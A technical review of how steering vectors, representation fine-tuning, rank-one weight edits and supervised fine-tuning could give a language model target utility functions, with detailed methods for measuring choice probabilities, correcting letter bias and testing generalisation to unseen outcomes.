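# Steering, Low-Rank Edits and Fine-Tuning as Ways to Give a Language Model Target Utilities

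## Target utilities and four ways to install them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. It answers questions about which of two states of the world it would prefer in the same way it answers any other question. Across thousands of such questions, its answers tend to be consistent enough for a utility function to summarise them. An outcome is a short description of a state of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that, given two outcomes, the model usually chooses the one with the higher number.

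Much of the current research starts from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), which fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models over 500 outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently. Some of the resulting rankings were ones no developer had asked for. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one life in Japan.

A developer who objects to such a ranking can try to replace it with target utilities, which are the utility function or set of choice probabilities the developer wants the model to have. Four methods might do this: adding a steering vector while the model runs, representation fine-tuning, a rank-one weight edit, and supervised fine-tuning. To tell whether any of them has worked, the developer has to measure what the model chooses.

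### From forced choices to probabilities

The starting point is the forced-choice question, which gives the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asks which it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues present the outcomes as observations about the state of the world, ask which implied state the model would prefer, and request a reply of only "A" or "B".

The same question can get different answers on different runs, because models normally pick each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities they have computed. Many models also lean towards one of the two option letters, A or B. For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues therefore gave the model each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 (which leaves the computed probabilities unchanged), and another ten times with the two outcomes swapped. If a model picks x nine times out of ten when x is option A, and six times out of ten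 when x is option B, the estimated probability that it picks x over y is 0.75.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) avoid repeated sampling where they can by reading the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities. At temperature 1.0, the model picks answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's logit minus B's. For closed models, whose developers hide the logits, Buchanan and Foster used repeated sampling.

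The lean towards one letter affects what counts as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, presenting the options in both orders. It answered "A" both times. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the prompt requires a choice. In support, they show that, for a wide range of models, utilities predict unseen choices markedly better after averaging over both orders.

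A fixed bonus for the letter A is a more mundane explanation that fits the car example equally well. The bonus determines the choice when two outcomes are close and is outweighed when they are far apart. The two explanations imply different strengths of preference. Suppose the model prefers x to y by 1 logit before a 5-logit bonus for the letter A is added. With x in first place the gap is 6 and the model picks x 99.8% of the time; with x in second place the gap is −4 and it picks x 1.8% of the time. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference, but without the bonus the model would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging the two logit gaps instead of the two probabilities recovers the true gap of 1, but this requires access to the logits.

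Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. The models ranked the portfolios fairly consistently, but how strongly they preferred one to another was less stable. The value a model attached to a portfolio could change when the portfolio was moved to another position, or when a third portfolio was added that was plainly worse than both. A target that consists only of a ranking is therefore easier to check than one that consists of exact probabilities.

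Forced choice can also make a model appear to have preferences it lacks. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) had 24 models compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Each model chose one of these neutral answers in between 48.2% and 100% of its comparisons. "Depends" doesn't quite mean indifference, and it may be the sensible reply to a vague moral question, but a forced-choice question would still require the model to answer A or B.

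### From probabilities to utilities

The Thurstonian model converts choice probabilities into utilities. It is an old idea: *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) traces the representation of paired judgments as differences in hidden utility to Thurstone's work of 1927. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, an outcome's utility is a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The mean is what people usually intend by "the utility" of an outcome, and the variance captures how much the choices involving it wobble. If the utilities of x and y vary independently, the probability of choosing x is

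P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so that Φ(0) = 0.5.

If outcome x has mean utility 1.0 and outcome y has mean utility 0.2, each with variance 0.5, the difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1. Dividing the first by the second gives a probability of choosing x over y of Φ(0.8), about 0.79, so the model should choose x roughly 79 of every 100 times it is asked. If both variances were 2, the divisor would be 2 and the probability would drop to Φ(0.4), about 0.66.

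Fitting runs this calculation backwards. A program starts with guessed means and variances, computes the probabilities they imply, compares them with the observed ones and adjusts the guesses until the mismatch stops shrinking. The remaining mismatch may still be large, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 parameters to account for them. A language model that chose x over y, y over z and z over x would fit badly, because x's mean cannot be above y's, y's above z's and z's above x's all at once. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle.

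Asking about every pair takes many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios at ten queries each, a total of 102,960 calls. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by choosing pairs adaptively. They start with a random set of pairs, fit the utilities, and then favour pairs whose means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar scheme for 500 items and needs 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the possible pairs.

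Adding 5 to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10, leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged, so utilities have no natural zero or unit. An instruction such as "raise the utility of x by 1" therefore has no definite effect until somebody fixes the scale. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does this by setting every σ to 1. Under that convention, the means in the worked case would give 0.71 instead of 0.79. A target written as choice probabilities doesn't require choosing a scale.

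### What a fitted utility function describes

A utility function fitted in this way describes the model's choices. It does not by itself show that the model holds values, wants anything, or will act on the ranking in other settings.

The strongest evidence for this caution comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the same models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Entries written for outcomes in the top third of a model's own ranking beat those written for outcomes in the bottom third in 51.2% of blind comparisons (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work when prompted to, since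 adding a direct appeal for effort produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time.

This null result covers only whether a model's ranking leads it to work harder for a reward. A model might not do so and still follow its ranking when choosing between actions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) suggests this may happen. In its experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and they still showed stable dispositions, including an aversion to tedious work.

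The ranking also depends on the character the model is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities over tasks for the open model Gemma-3-27B, once in its default assistant role and once under a prompt that made it play an evil persona. The two sets had a correlation of −0.146. A developer who installs target utilities has to decide whether they should hold only for the default assistant or under any prompt a user might write.

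Here, saying that a model "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it chooses that outcome more often. This is enough to define a target and measure how far the model is from it.

### Where a change can act

The models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it.

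Many steps inside the layers compute Wh + b, where h is the incoming vector, W is a weight matrix (a table of numbers learned in training) and b is a bias, a vector that is the same for every input. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into logits, including those for "A" and "B".

We can intervene on a model's weights, which are the same for every prompt, or on its activations, which are computed anew each time. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes the weights, from steering, which changes the activations, and prompting, which changes only the input. Prompting is the easiest of the three to apply, but it may be a poor way to install a whole ranking of values. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking of 16 values into its instructions, its choices in concrete dilemmas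 often matched that ranking less well than before.

### The four methods

A steering vector is a fixed vector that an operator scales by a chosen strength and adds to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs. The operator usually computes it beforehand, for instance from the difference between the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. For preferences, one set could describe outcomes with high target utility and the other outcomes with low target utility. Steering doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector, but only someone with access to the activations can apply it.

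*ReFT* (2024) introduced representation fine-tuning, which replaces the fixed vector with a small function that edits activations at chosen layers and token positions. A developer trains this function on example answers without changing the model's weights, and the operator must run it alongside the model. In the main variant, LoReFT, the function changes the activation along only a few directions and computes the new values from the activation itself, so the edit can differ from one outcome to the next.

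A rank-one weight edit adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to a weight matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it can change all 16.8 million entries, yet 8,192 numbers specify it. Someone with access to the weights makes the edit once, before the model is deployed, by either calculating the two vectors directly or training them. The trained version is the lowest-rank case of LoRA, a widely used form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each matrix to a low rank that the developer chooses. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies models that generate images and video, describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The same relation holds in language models because the matrix algebra is the same.

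Supervised fine-tuning trains all or a large part of the model's weights on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The examples can be written answers or, for utilities, target probabilities for "A" and "B", as when Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on the votes of a simulated citizen assembly. Fine-tuning happens before deployment and requires either access to the weights or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service.

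### What decides between them

In practice, the methods differ in four ways. The first is accuracy, meaning how closely the model's choices match the target and how much task competence (the ability to give coherent, relevant answers) the model loses. The second is persistence, or how further training affects the new ranking. The third is deployability, which depends on whether the method requires open weights or also works through a paid interface. The fourth, storage, is more theoretical and concerns whether an edit's success or failure reveals where in the network the ranking is stored.

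No known study installs the same utility function by all four methods. Ostermann and colleagues observe that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Little work deals with utilities directly, and its coverage is uneven. The citizen-assembly experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards preset attitudes to risk, using a utility function with a single adjustable number. Gilg and colleagues built a steering vector from fitted utilities and used it to change which task the model chose, but they did not aim for a complete target ranking.

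The rest of the evidence comes from comparisons of two or three methods on related targets. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning of selected weights. Its targets are psychopathic tendencies, power-seeking and a set of concepts that the model should bring into its text. In that paper, "utility" means task competence. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) measures task accuracy and finds that trained activation edits come within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters.

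Such results apply only partly to target utilities. To change power-seeking, a method has to raise or lower a single quantity. A target over 500 outcomes specifies the position of each outcome relative to the other 499, so a method that shifted every outcome's utility by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

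## How to test whether a model has the target utilities

A developer could test any of the four methods by asking the edited model forced-choice questions and counting how often its answers agree with the target. That count is easy to misread because the unedited model may already agree with the target most of the time, and an edit can change how a model answers A/B questions without changing much else.

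### Fixing the target and the starting point

Before changing the model, the developer should write the target as a list of choice probabilities, which gives the probability that the model should pick x over y for each test question. The Thurstonian formula converts target utilities into these probabilities once the developer has fixed the scale. The target can also be a ranking alone, but then the test can only check which outcome the model favours, not how strongly.

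Targets that come from votes are noisy. In the citizen-assembly experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, six simulated citizens voted on each question, so every target probability was a multiple of one sixth. If the wider population favours x over y by 60 to 40, six random voters will produce a majority for x only 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and a majority for y 18% of the time. A model that matched the population would therefore still lose points on close questions like this one.

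The developer also needs to know how closely the model matched the target before training. Llama-3.1-8B, the open model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned, agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before fine-tuning. This isn't very surprising, since almost any sensible target ranks a fall in global poverty above an asteroid strike. Fine-tuning raised agreement to 90.6%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to full agreement.

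A before-and-after comparison shows only the net change. Out of every 1,000 questions, the fine-tuning could have corrected 174 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 240 and spoiled 66. Both give 90.6%, but the second edit does a good deal of damage, so it is better to report the corrected and spoiled answers separately.

### Unseen pairs and unseen outcomes

"Held-out accuracy" has two meanings in this literature. Zhou and Ackerman use it for how well a fitted utility function predicts the model's own remaining choices, which tests whether any utility function describes the model. The other meaning, which we need for judging an edit, is how often the model agrees with the target on questions that were absent from its training. A model that consistently follows the wrong ranking can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

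The easier way to test an edit is to hold out some pairs of outcomes. For example, a model might train on choices between a kayak and a horse and between a horse and $10, then be tested on the choice between a kayak and $10. Both outcomes appeared in training, so a method that only stored one number for each outcome would pass. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model this way. They drew 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and trained on 80% of the questions, so the average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. They don't describe a test on outcomes left out of training entirely.

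Holding outcomes out of training makes the test harder, because the model gets no direct information about their target utilities. It has to place each new outcome by what it shares with the old ones, which only works if the edit has changed something more general than the utilities of individual outcomes. Developers usually want this kind of generalization. Someone who objects to GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in different countries presumably wants them gone for every country, including those missing from the training set.

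Holding 100 of 500 outcomes out of training leaves 79,800 pairs in which both outcomes appeared in training, 40,000 in which one did and 4,950 in which neither did. These groups need separate scores. In a mixed pair, the model can choose correctly using only the familiar outcome, because if training put that outcome near the top of the ranking, picking it is usually right whatever the other outcome is. Only the 4,950 pairs of unseen outcomes rule this out.

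Choosing the 100 at random may also make the test too easy. The animal outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman used combine a species with a number, as in 60 giant pandas saved from dying. If the training set includes saving one giant panda, a model tested on saving 60 has already learned most of what it needs, so the test has to use species that are left out of training entirely.

This test is informative only if the target implies something about the unseen outcomes. A citizen assembly can extend its target by voting on new outcomes. Buchanan and Foster's target was a formula that computes a portfolio's utility from its expected return and risk, so it covers any portfolio. But if an experimenter assigns 500 utilities at random, to make sure that the model couldn't have held them already, no pattern connects the familiar outcomes to the unseen ones, and we can't conclude anything about the method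 if the model fails on the unseen ones.

### Scoring the match

Majority-label accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's more likely answer is also the target's. It is the easiest score to understand, but it ignores strength of preference. A model that picks x with probability 0.51 is marked correct when the target is 0.95, while a model at 0.49 is marked wrong when the target is 0.51.

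The average error in the probabilities is the absolute difference between the model's probability and the target's, averaged over all the questions. Anyone who can read the model's logits can compute it exactly. With a closed model, the probabilities have to be estimated from samples, which adds noise. If the model's true probability is 0.73, an estimate from twenty samples will be off by about 0.08 on average, so a measured error of 0.08 could come from a model that matches the target perfectly. The average error also gives fairly little weight to differences in odds when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04, but they correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 99 to 1.

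The correlation between fitted and target utilities compares the two rankings overall but does not depend on scale, so it cannot detect a general weakening of the preferences. If an edit puts every outcome in the right order but makes every gap between utilities half the target size, the correlation is still 1, even though an option the model should choose with probability 0.73 is chosen with probability 0.62.

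A high overall correlation is also weak evidence that the model ranks any particular group of outcomes correctly. Most of the correlation comes from the broad division between good news and disasters, so a few dozen country outcomes with similar target utilities could be in the reverse of the target order without lowering it much. A developer who cares about those countries should compute the correlation for them alone.

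Even the utilities of political opponents can correlate positively, so zero is not the natural baseline when correlating a model's utilities with the target. Mazeika and colleagues had a model play various US politicians and compared the utilities it expressed in each role. The correlation was 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump, the least similar pair.

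Finally, the correlation is only useful if a utility function still describes the edited model's choices. An edit might make those choices so erratic that the fitted means are meaningless. Zhou and Ackerman required each fit to predict at least 85% of held-out choices before using it, and the same check makes sense after an edit.

### When a letter bias looks like a changed preference

Averaging the probabilities from the two option orders only partly removes a model's bias towards "A" or "B". The averaged result can therefore mislead when the edit changes that bias.

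Suppose a model prefers x to y with log-odds of 1, so it should pick x with probability 0.73. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of picking x and the probability of picking y. When the model can only answer "A" or "B", they equal the logit gap. Now suppose an edit leaves this preference unchanged but adds 2 to the log-odds of answering "A". When x is option A, the log-odds of picking x rise to 3 and the probability to 0.95. When x is option B, the log-odds fall to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The average probability is 0.61, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the edit had weakened the model's preference for x.

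The same bias distorts other preferences by different amounts:

| True log-odds for x | Probability without bias | x as option A | x as option B | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Every average stays on the correct side of 0.5, so majority-label accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The error in the probabilities does, but it can mislead in either direction. For example, if the target for the second row had been 0.61, this edit would have scored as a complete success.

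The remedy is to average log-odds instead of probabilities, as Buchanan and Foster do. The same two measurements also give the size of the letter bias. In the example, the log-odds of A over B are 3 when x is option A and 1 when x is option B. Half the difference is the true preference, 1, and half the sum is the letter bias, 2. A test of an edit should report the preference and the letter bias, both before and after the edit.

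This is harder with closed models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier findings that models respond more to an option's letter than to its place in the list. It also reports that neither telling a model that the order is random nor letting it reason first eliminates the bias. For hosted models that return only text, it concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy. But the tester still has to use the reordered answers to correct for the bias. With ten samples per order, the model in the example would pick x all ten times in about 62% of runs with x as option A, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem for closed models by fitting all the menus together, with one extra constant for the average bias toward the letter A. This assumes that the bias is about equally strong on every question.

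A more direct check is to offer the model two identical options. Buchanan and Foster paired each of 170 portfolios with itself and scored the result from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (an even split). The edited model in the example would answer "A" 88% of the time and score 0.24. GPT-4o scored 0.009. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.84 before they fine-tuned it towards their risk targets and about 0.99 afterwards. So real edits do change the letter bias. This one nearly removed it, which alone would have made preferences look stronger to a tester who averaged probabilities.

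Overall averages can stay stable while individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports how often a model chose "unknown" on a test of social bias when the researchers rotated the three answer options. Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer depending on the order. A target over 500 outcomes depends on individual answers like these, although this study did not test utilities.

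### From answers to behaviour

One-letter answers are only a small part of what a model produces. Mazeika and colleagues also asked their models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They counted how often a model chose the option with the highest value under its own fitted utilities. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 36.6% of the time before the citizen-assembly fine-tuning and 30.0% after it, which the paper describes as mostly preserved. That description seems generous, since the rate fell by nearly a fifth. The score also measures agreement with the model's own utilities, but a test of whether the model has the target utilities should count how often its open answers match the option the target ranks highest.

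Preferences can shift further when a model has to interact with another player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models show in standard one-shot questionnaires with those that best explain their moves in strategic games. The models put more weight on the partner's payoff in the questionnaires than in the games. The weight on the environment was high for every model in the questionnaires and substantially lower in the games. An edit that looks successful on a questionnaire could therefore leave a model's play in the games largely unchanged.

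The most demanding test is whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman ran it on seven models, using the utilities those models already had. They used four sets of outcomes: lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and US policy proposals. They fitted a utility function for each model on each set, 28 in all. Each fit covered 136 to 168 outcomes, with 5% of the pairs held out. Accuracy on the held-out pairs ranged from 88.9% to 100%. The rankings also passed a sanity check, since the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

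In the writing competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two prompts in each pair were identical except that the outcome was high-ranked in one and low-ranked in the other. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and set of outcomes, or 8,400 in all. Three other language models compared the two entries in each pair, in both orders, without seeing the promised reward.

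The win rate for high-utility outcomes was 51.2% overall and ranged from 47.9% for translation to 53.8% for grant abstracts. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect, so Zhou and Ackerman checked whether theirs could. An explicit appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", gave a win rate of 61.2%. The models didn't ignore the promised reward either. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no reward on offer. That may reflect harm-avoidance training, since the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models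 to avoid.

Some room for doubt remains. The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs and called the rest ties, and the 95% confidence interval for the win rate extends to 53.6%. When the researchers split the pairs into ten groups by utility gap, the group with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate didn't rise steadily across the groups and the overall trend was not significant. In three of the four sets, even the low-ranked outcomes were lives saved, so the contrast was only between more and less favoured good causes. The policies differed more sharply but also showed no significant trend. The researchers left out the newest frontier models because of the cost, and they didn't test any model with installed utilities.

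If a model's original utilities never affected how hard it worked, it would be odd to call an edit a failure because the edited model fails the effort test. A fairer standard for calling the target utilities "installed" is that they govern whatever the original utilities governed. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. On that evidence, a developer should expect installed utilities to change donation advice and refusals, but shouldn't expect them to change the quality of an essay.

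The developer therefore has to run the behavioural tests twice, on the unedited model with its own ranking and on the edited model with the target. If the edited model began to write better essays for outcomes that the target ranks highly, the edit would have added a motive, and the developer would want to know. A developer who has only A/B results can say that the model's A/B answers follow the target, but hasn't measured enough to call the target "installed" without that qualification.

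### Checking that the model still works

An edit is useless if it reaches the target utilities by ruining the model's abilities, so the last part of the test measures task competence. Researchers usually run standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding before and after the edit, under the same conditions.

The preference test can include some checks of its own, such as the total probability that the model gives to "A" and "B". Buchanan and Foster found that Llama-3.1-70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens even without an edit. If an edit raises that share, the A/B answers describe less of what the model would actually write. Another check uses questions that have a right answer under any reasonable target. For example, all twelve models in that study preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. If an edited model starts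 to get such questions wrong, it has become confused, even if it agrees with the target elsewhere.

Multiple-choice benchmarks may miss a decline in open-ended writing. Zhou and Ackerman's method of blind comparison would be a good way to check for one, by comparing the edited model's writing with the unedited model's. Their judges could clearly detect the improvement from pleading with a model to try harder, so they should be able to detect a loss of similar size.

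Mazeika and colleagues added a second term to their training objective that penalised changes to the model's activations on ordinary text. They write that this preserved performance but give no competence scores. Without those scores, it is hard to interpret the fall from 36.6% to 30.0% on the open questions. The fine-tuning may have made the model's free choices depend less on its utilities, or it may just have made the model worse at answering them.

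## What each form of edit can change in a ranking

An edit's mathematical form partly determines how closely it can match a target. An edit can reorder outcomes only if its effect differs between them. A fixed vector adds the same numbers to the activations for every outcome, while a change to the weights can add different numbers for different outcomes.

### One formula for three edits

For any step that turns an incoming vector h into Wh + b, Xu and colleagues write an edit as

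h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where ΔW and Δb are the changes to the weights and the bias, and m₁ and m₂ set how strongly each change applies. Compared with the original output, the edit adds m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb. The ΔW term depends on h, and therefore on the outcome in the prompt. The Δb term is the same for every prompt.

A steering vector changes only the bias. LoRA changes only the weights, by adding a low-rank matrix. Local fine-tuning, which trains selected weights without a limit on rank, changes both the weights and the bias.

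The edits also differ greatly in size. Each layer of a transformer ends with an MLP, a small network that processes one token at a time. The last matrix in the MLP, called the down-projection, turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Edit | What it changes | What it adds to the output | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | b | the same vector for every input | 4,096 |
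| Rank-one weight edit | W | one fixed vector, scaled by a number computed from the input | 18,432 |
| Local fine-tuning | W and b | a vector that can vary freely with the input | about 58.7 million |

A rank-16 LoRA has about 295,000 parameters, sixteen times as many as a rank-one edit but only 0.5% as many as the full matrix.

Xu and colleagues trained weights or LoRA on the down-projection but added their steering vectors to the residual stream. If a model adds the MLP's output straight to the residual stream, adding a constant vector to either one has the same effect.

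### Why a constant vector leaves the ranking alone

A toy model shows what these forms mean for utilities. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let h(o) be the activation for outcome o at some layer, and suppose that later layers compute the utility as a weighted sum of its entries:

U(o) = w·h(o)

The vector w is the read-out, the direction in activation space from which later layers take the value of an outcome.

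Some evidence suggests that real models come close to this. Gilg and colleagues fitted a linear formula of this kind, called a probe, to the utilities of 4,000 tasks. On tasks outside the training set, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics missing from the training data. Testing on new tasks is essential because Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, more than the number of training tasks, so a linear formula could fit the training data perfectly without generalizing.

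Now take three outcomes, x, y and z, with the activations (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1), and let w be (1, 0). The utilities are then just the first entries: 2, 1 and 0. Adding a steering vector v to every activation gives

U′(o) = w·h(o) + w·v

The added term is the same for every outcome. If v is (5, 7), the utilities become 7, 6 and 5. The gaps between them don't change, so all the choice probabilities stay the same. Making the vector stronger doesn't change this unless the operator treats the two options in a question differently.

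The vector could still change the model's answers by adding a constant to the logit gap between "A" and "B" at the last token, but that would be a bias toward one letter rather than a new preference.

### How a rank-one edit reorders outcomes

A rank-one edit in the toy model replaces h with h + a(b·h), where a is the edit's column vector and b its row vector (from here on, b no longer means the bias). The number b·h measures how strongly the pattern b is present in the activation, and the edit adds that many copies of a. The utility becomes

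U′(o) = w·h(o) + (w·a)(b·h(o))

With a = (0.5, 0) and b = (0, 1), the edit adds half of the second entry to the first:

| Outcome | Activation | Original utility | After adding v = (5, 7) | After the rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (2, 0) | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| y | (1, 3) | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| z | (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Outcome y now ranks above x. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the Thurstonian probability of choosing x over y falls from 0.84 to 0.31.

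The second entry could stand for something the model represents but doesn't use when it ranks outcomes, such as how many people an outcome affects. The edit makes the model use that feature. With a different b, the edit could instead cancel the effect of a feature the model already uses, such as the country where people live.

In fact, a rank-one edit can reach any linear target when there is only one read-out. Suppose the target utilities are w*·h(o) for some other vector w*. Set b to w* − w and choose a so that w·a = 1. Then

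U′(o) = w·h(o) + (w* − w)·h(o) = w*·h(o)

which is the target. Setting w* to −w reverses the entire ranking. A full-rank edit can do no better in this toy model. It replaces h with Mh for some matrix M, and w·Mh is again just a weighted sum of the entries of h.

The toy model edits activations, but the same change can be made in the weights. If the next matrix W is applied to the edited activation, the output is Wh + (Wa)(b·h), so the equivalent change to W also has rank one. Every matrix that takes this activation as input needs a corresponding change. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a related result for a method that steers a chosen set of features. As long as the network is approximately linear near the original activation, the steering is equivalent to a restricted LoRA-style update of the downstream matrices, plus a bias term.

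The linearity requirement is easy to meet when each activation has more entries than there are outcomes. With 500 outcomes and 4,096 entries per activation, any list of 500 utilities, even a random one, has a w* that fits it exactly, provided that no outcome's activation is a weighted sum of the others. A rank-one edit could therefore match the target perfectly on the training outcomes and still assign arbitrary utilities to new ones. If two outcomes have nearly identical activations, as saving 59 pandas and saving 60 probably do, giving them different utilities may take a very large edit, which would change much else.

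Whether an edit gives unseen outcomes the right utilities depends on whether the target is linear in features that the model already represents. Suppose a target assigns a utility of 1 to a tax cut alone or a spending rise alone, and 0 to both together or neither. If the activations contain only one feature for the tax cut and one for the spending rise, any linear formula that is right for each policy alone and for neither must assign 2 to both together. Raising the rank of a linear edit doesn't solve this, because the model needs a feature for the combination or a non-linear step that computes one.

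### When one read-out is not enough

A model may use different read-outs for different kinds of behaviour, such as answering A/B questions, writing and choosing actions. Suppose the toy model's read-out for writing is (0, 1), so the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 1 when it writes. The rank-one edit above changes only the first entry of each activation, so it does not change these utilities. The model would answer questions according to the target but still write according to its old ranking.

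To give both read-outs the target utilities 2, 2.5 and 0.5, an edit would have to add 0, 1.5 and 0.5 for answering, and 2, −0.5 and −0.5 for writing. A rank-two edit can make both changes, but a rank-one edit can't, because it adds multiples of a single pattern, b·h(o), to every read-out. In general, the required rank is the number of independent changes to be made across the read-outs.

Gilg and colleagues found signs that real models have more than one relevant direction. Removing the probe's direction from Gemma's activations left its choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs. Changes in preference between personas also involved at least two directions. Adding the probe's direction to Qwen's activations barely affected its choices, even though the probe predicted them well. A direction that predicts utilities may therefore not be the one that later layers use, so an edit aimed at it could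 fail to change the model's choices.

"Rank one" usually describes the edit to each matrix, not to the whole model. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) derives the smallest rank at which adapters in every layer of a purely linear network can reproduce a linear target exactly. Each adapter can supply part of the change, since rank-one edits in ten layers can combine into an overall change of rank ten. A developer who trains rank-one LoRA throughout a model therefore has more freedom than the toy model allows.

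Raising the rank beyond a task-dependent threshold also makes generalisation worse, according to earlier findings cited in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). The paper distinguishes what a given rank can express from how many examples are needed to learn it. The citizen-assembly experiment by Mazeika and colleagues used about 10,200 training questions. Training one full down-projection on them would adjust almost 5,800 numbers per question, compared with 1.8 for a rank-one edit. Many different full-rank edits would fit those questions equally well but order unseen outcomes differently.

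### What gets lost in converting one edit into another

Researchers can convert steering vectors into weight edits and vice versa. The two versions may work similarly for a behaviour such as caution, but when the target is a ranking, the conversion can change the resulting ranking.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) builds a rank-one weight edit from a steering vector. Its column vector points in the steering direction, and the method constructs its row vector from the weight matrix's average input and main input directions. The edit persists in the weights, but its strength now varies with the input.

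A simplified version of the weight edit, which uses only the average input, already reorders the toy outcomes. Their average activation is (1, 4/3). If the row vector is scaled so that the edit adds exactly the steering vector (1, 0) at that average, the edit adds 0.72 to the utility of x, 1.8 to that of y and 0.48 to that of z, giving 2.72, 2.8 and 0.48. Adding the steering vector directly would give 3, 2 and 1. Both methods raise the utilities by 1 on average, but the weight edit also puts y ahead of x. This unintended change happens because y's activation has the largest dot product with the average.

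In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) convert in the opposite direction, from a LoRA update to a steering vector. They compute how a layer's activations begin to change as the update's strength rises from zero, then average this change over many inputs to get the vector. Their bound on the averaging error grows with the square of how fast the update's effect changes from one input to another.

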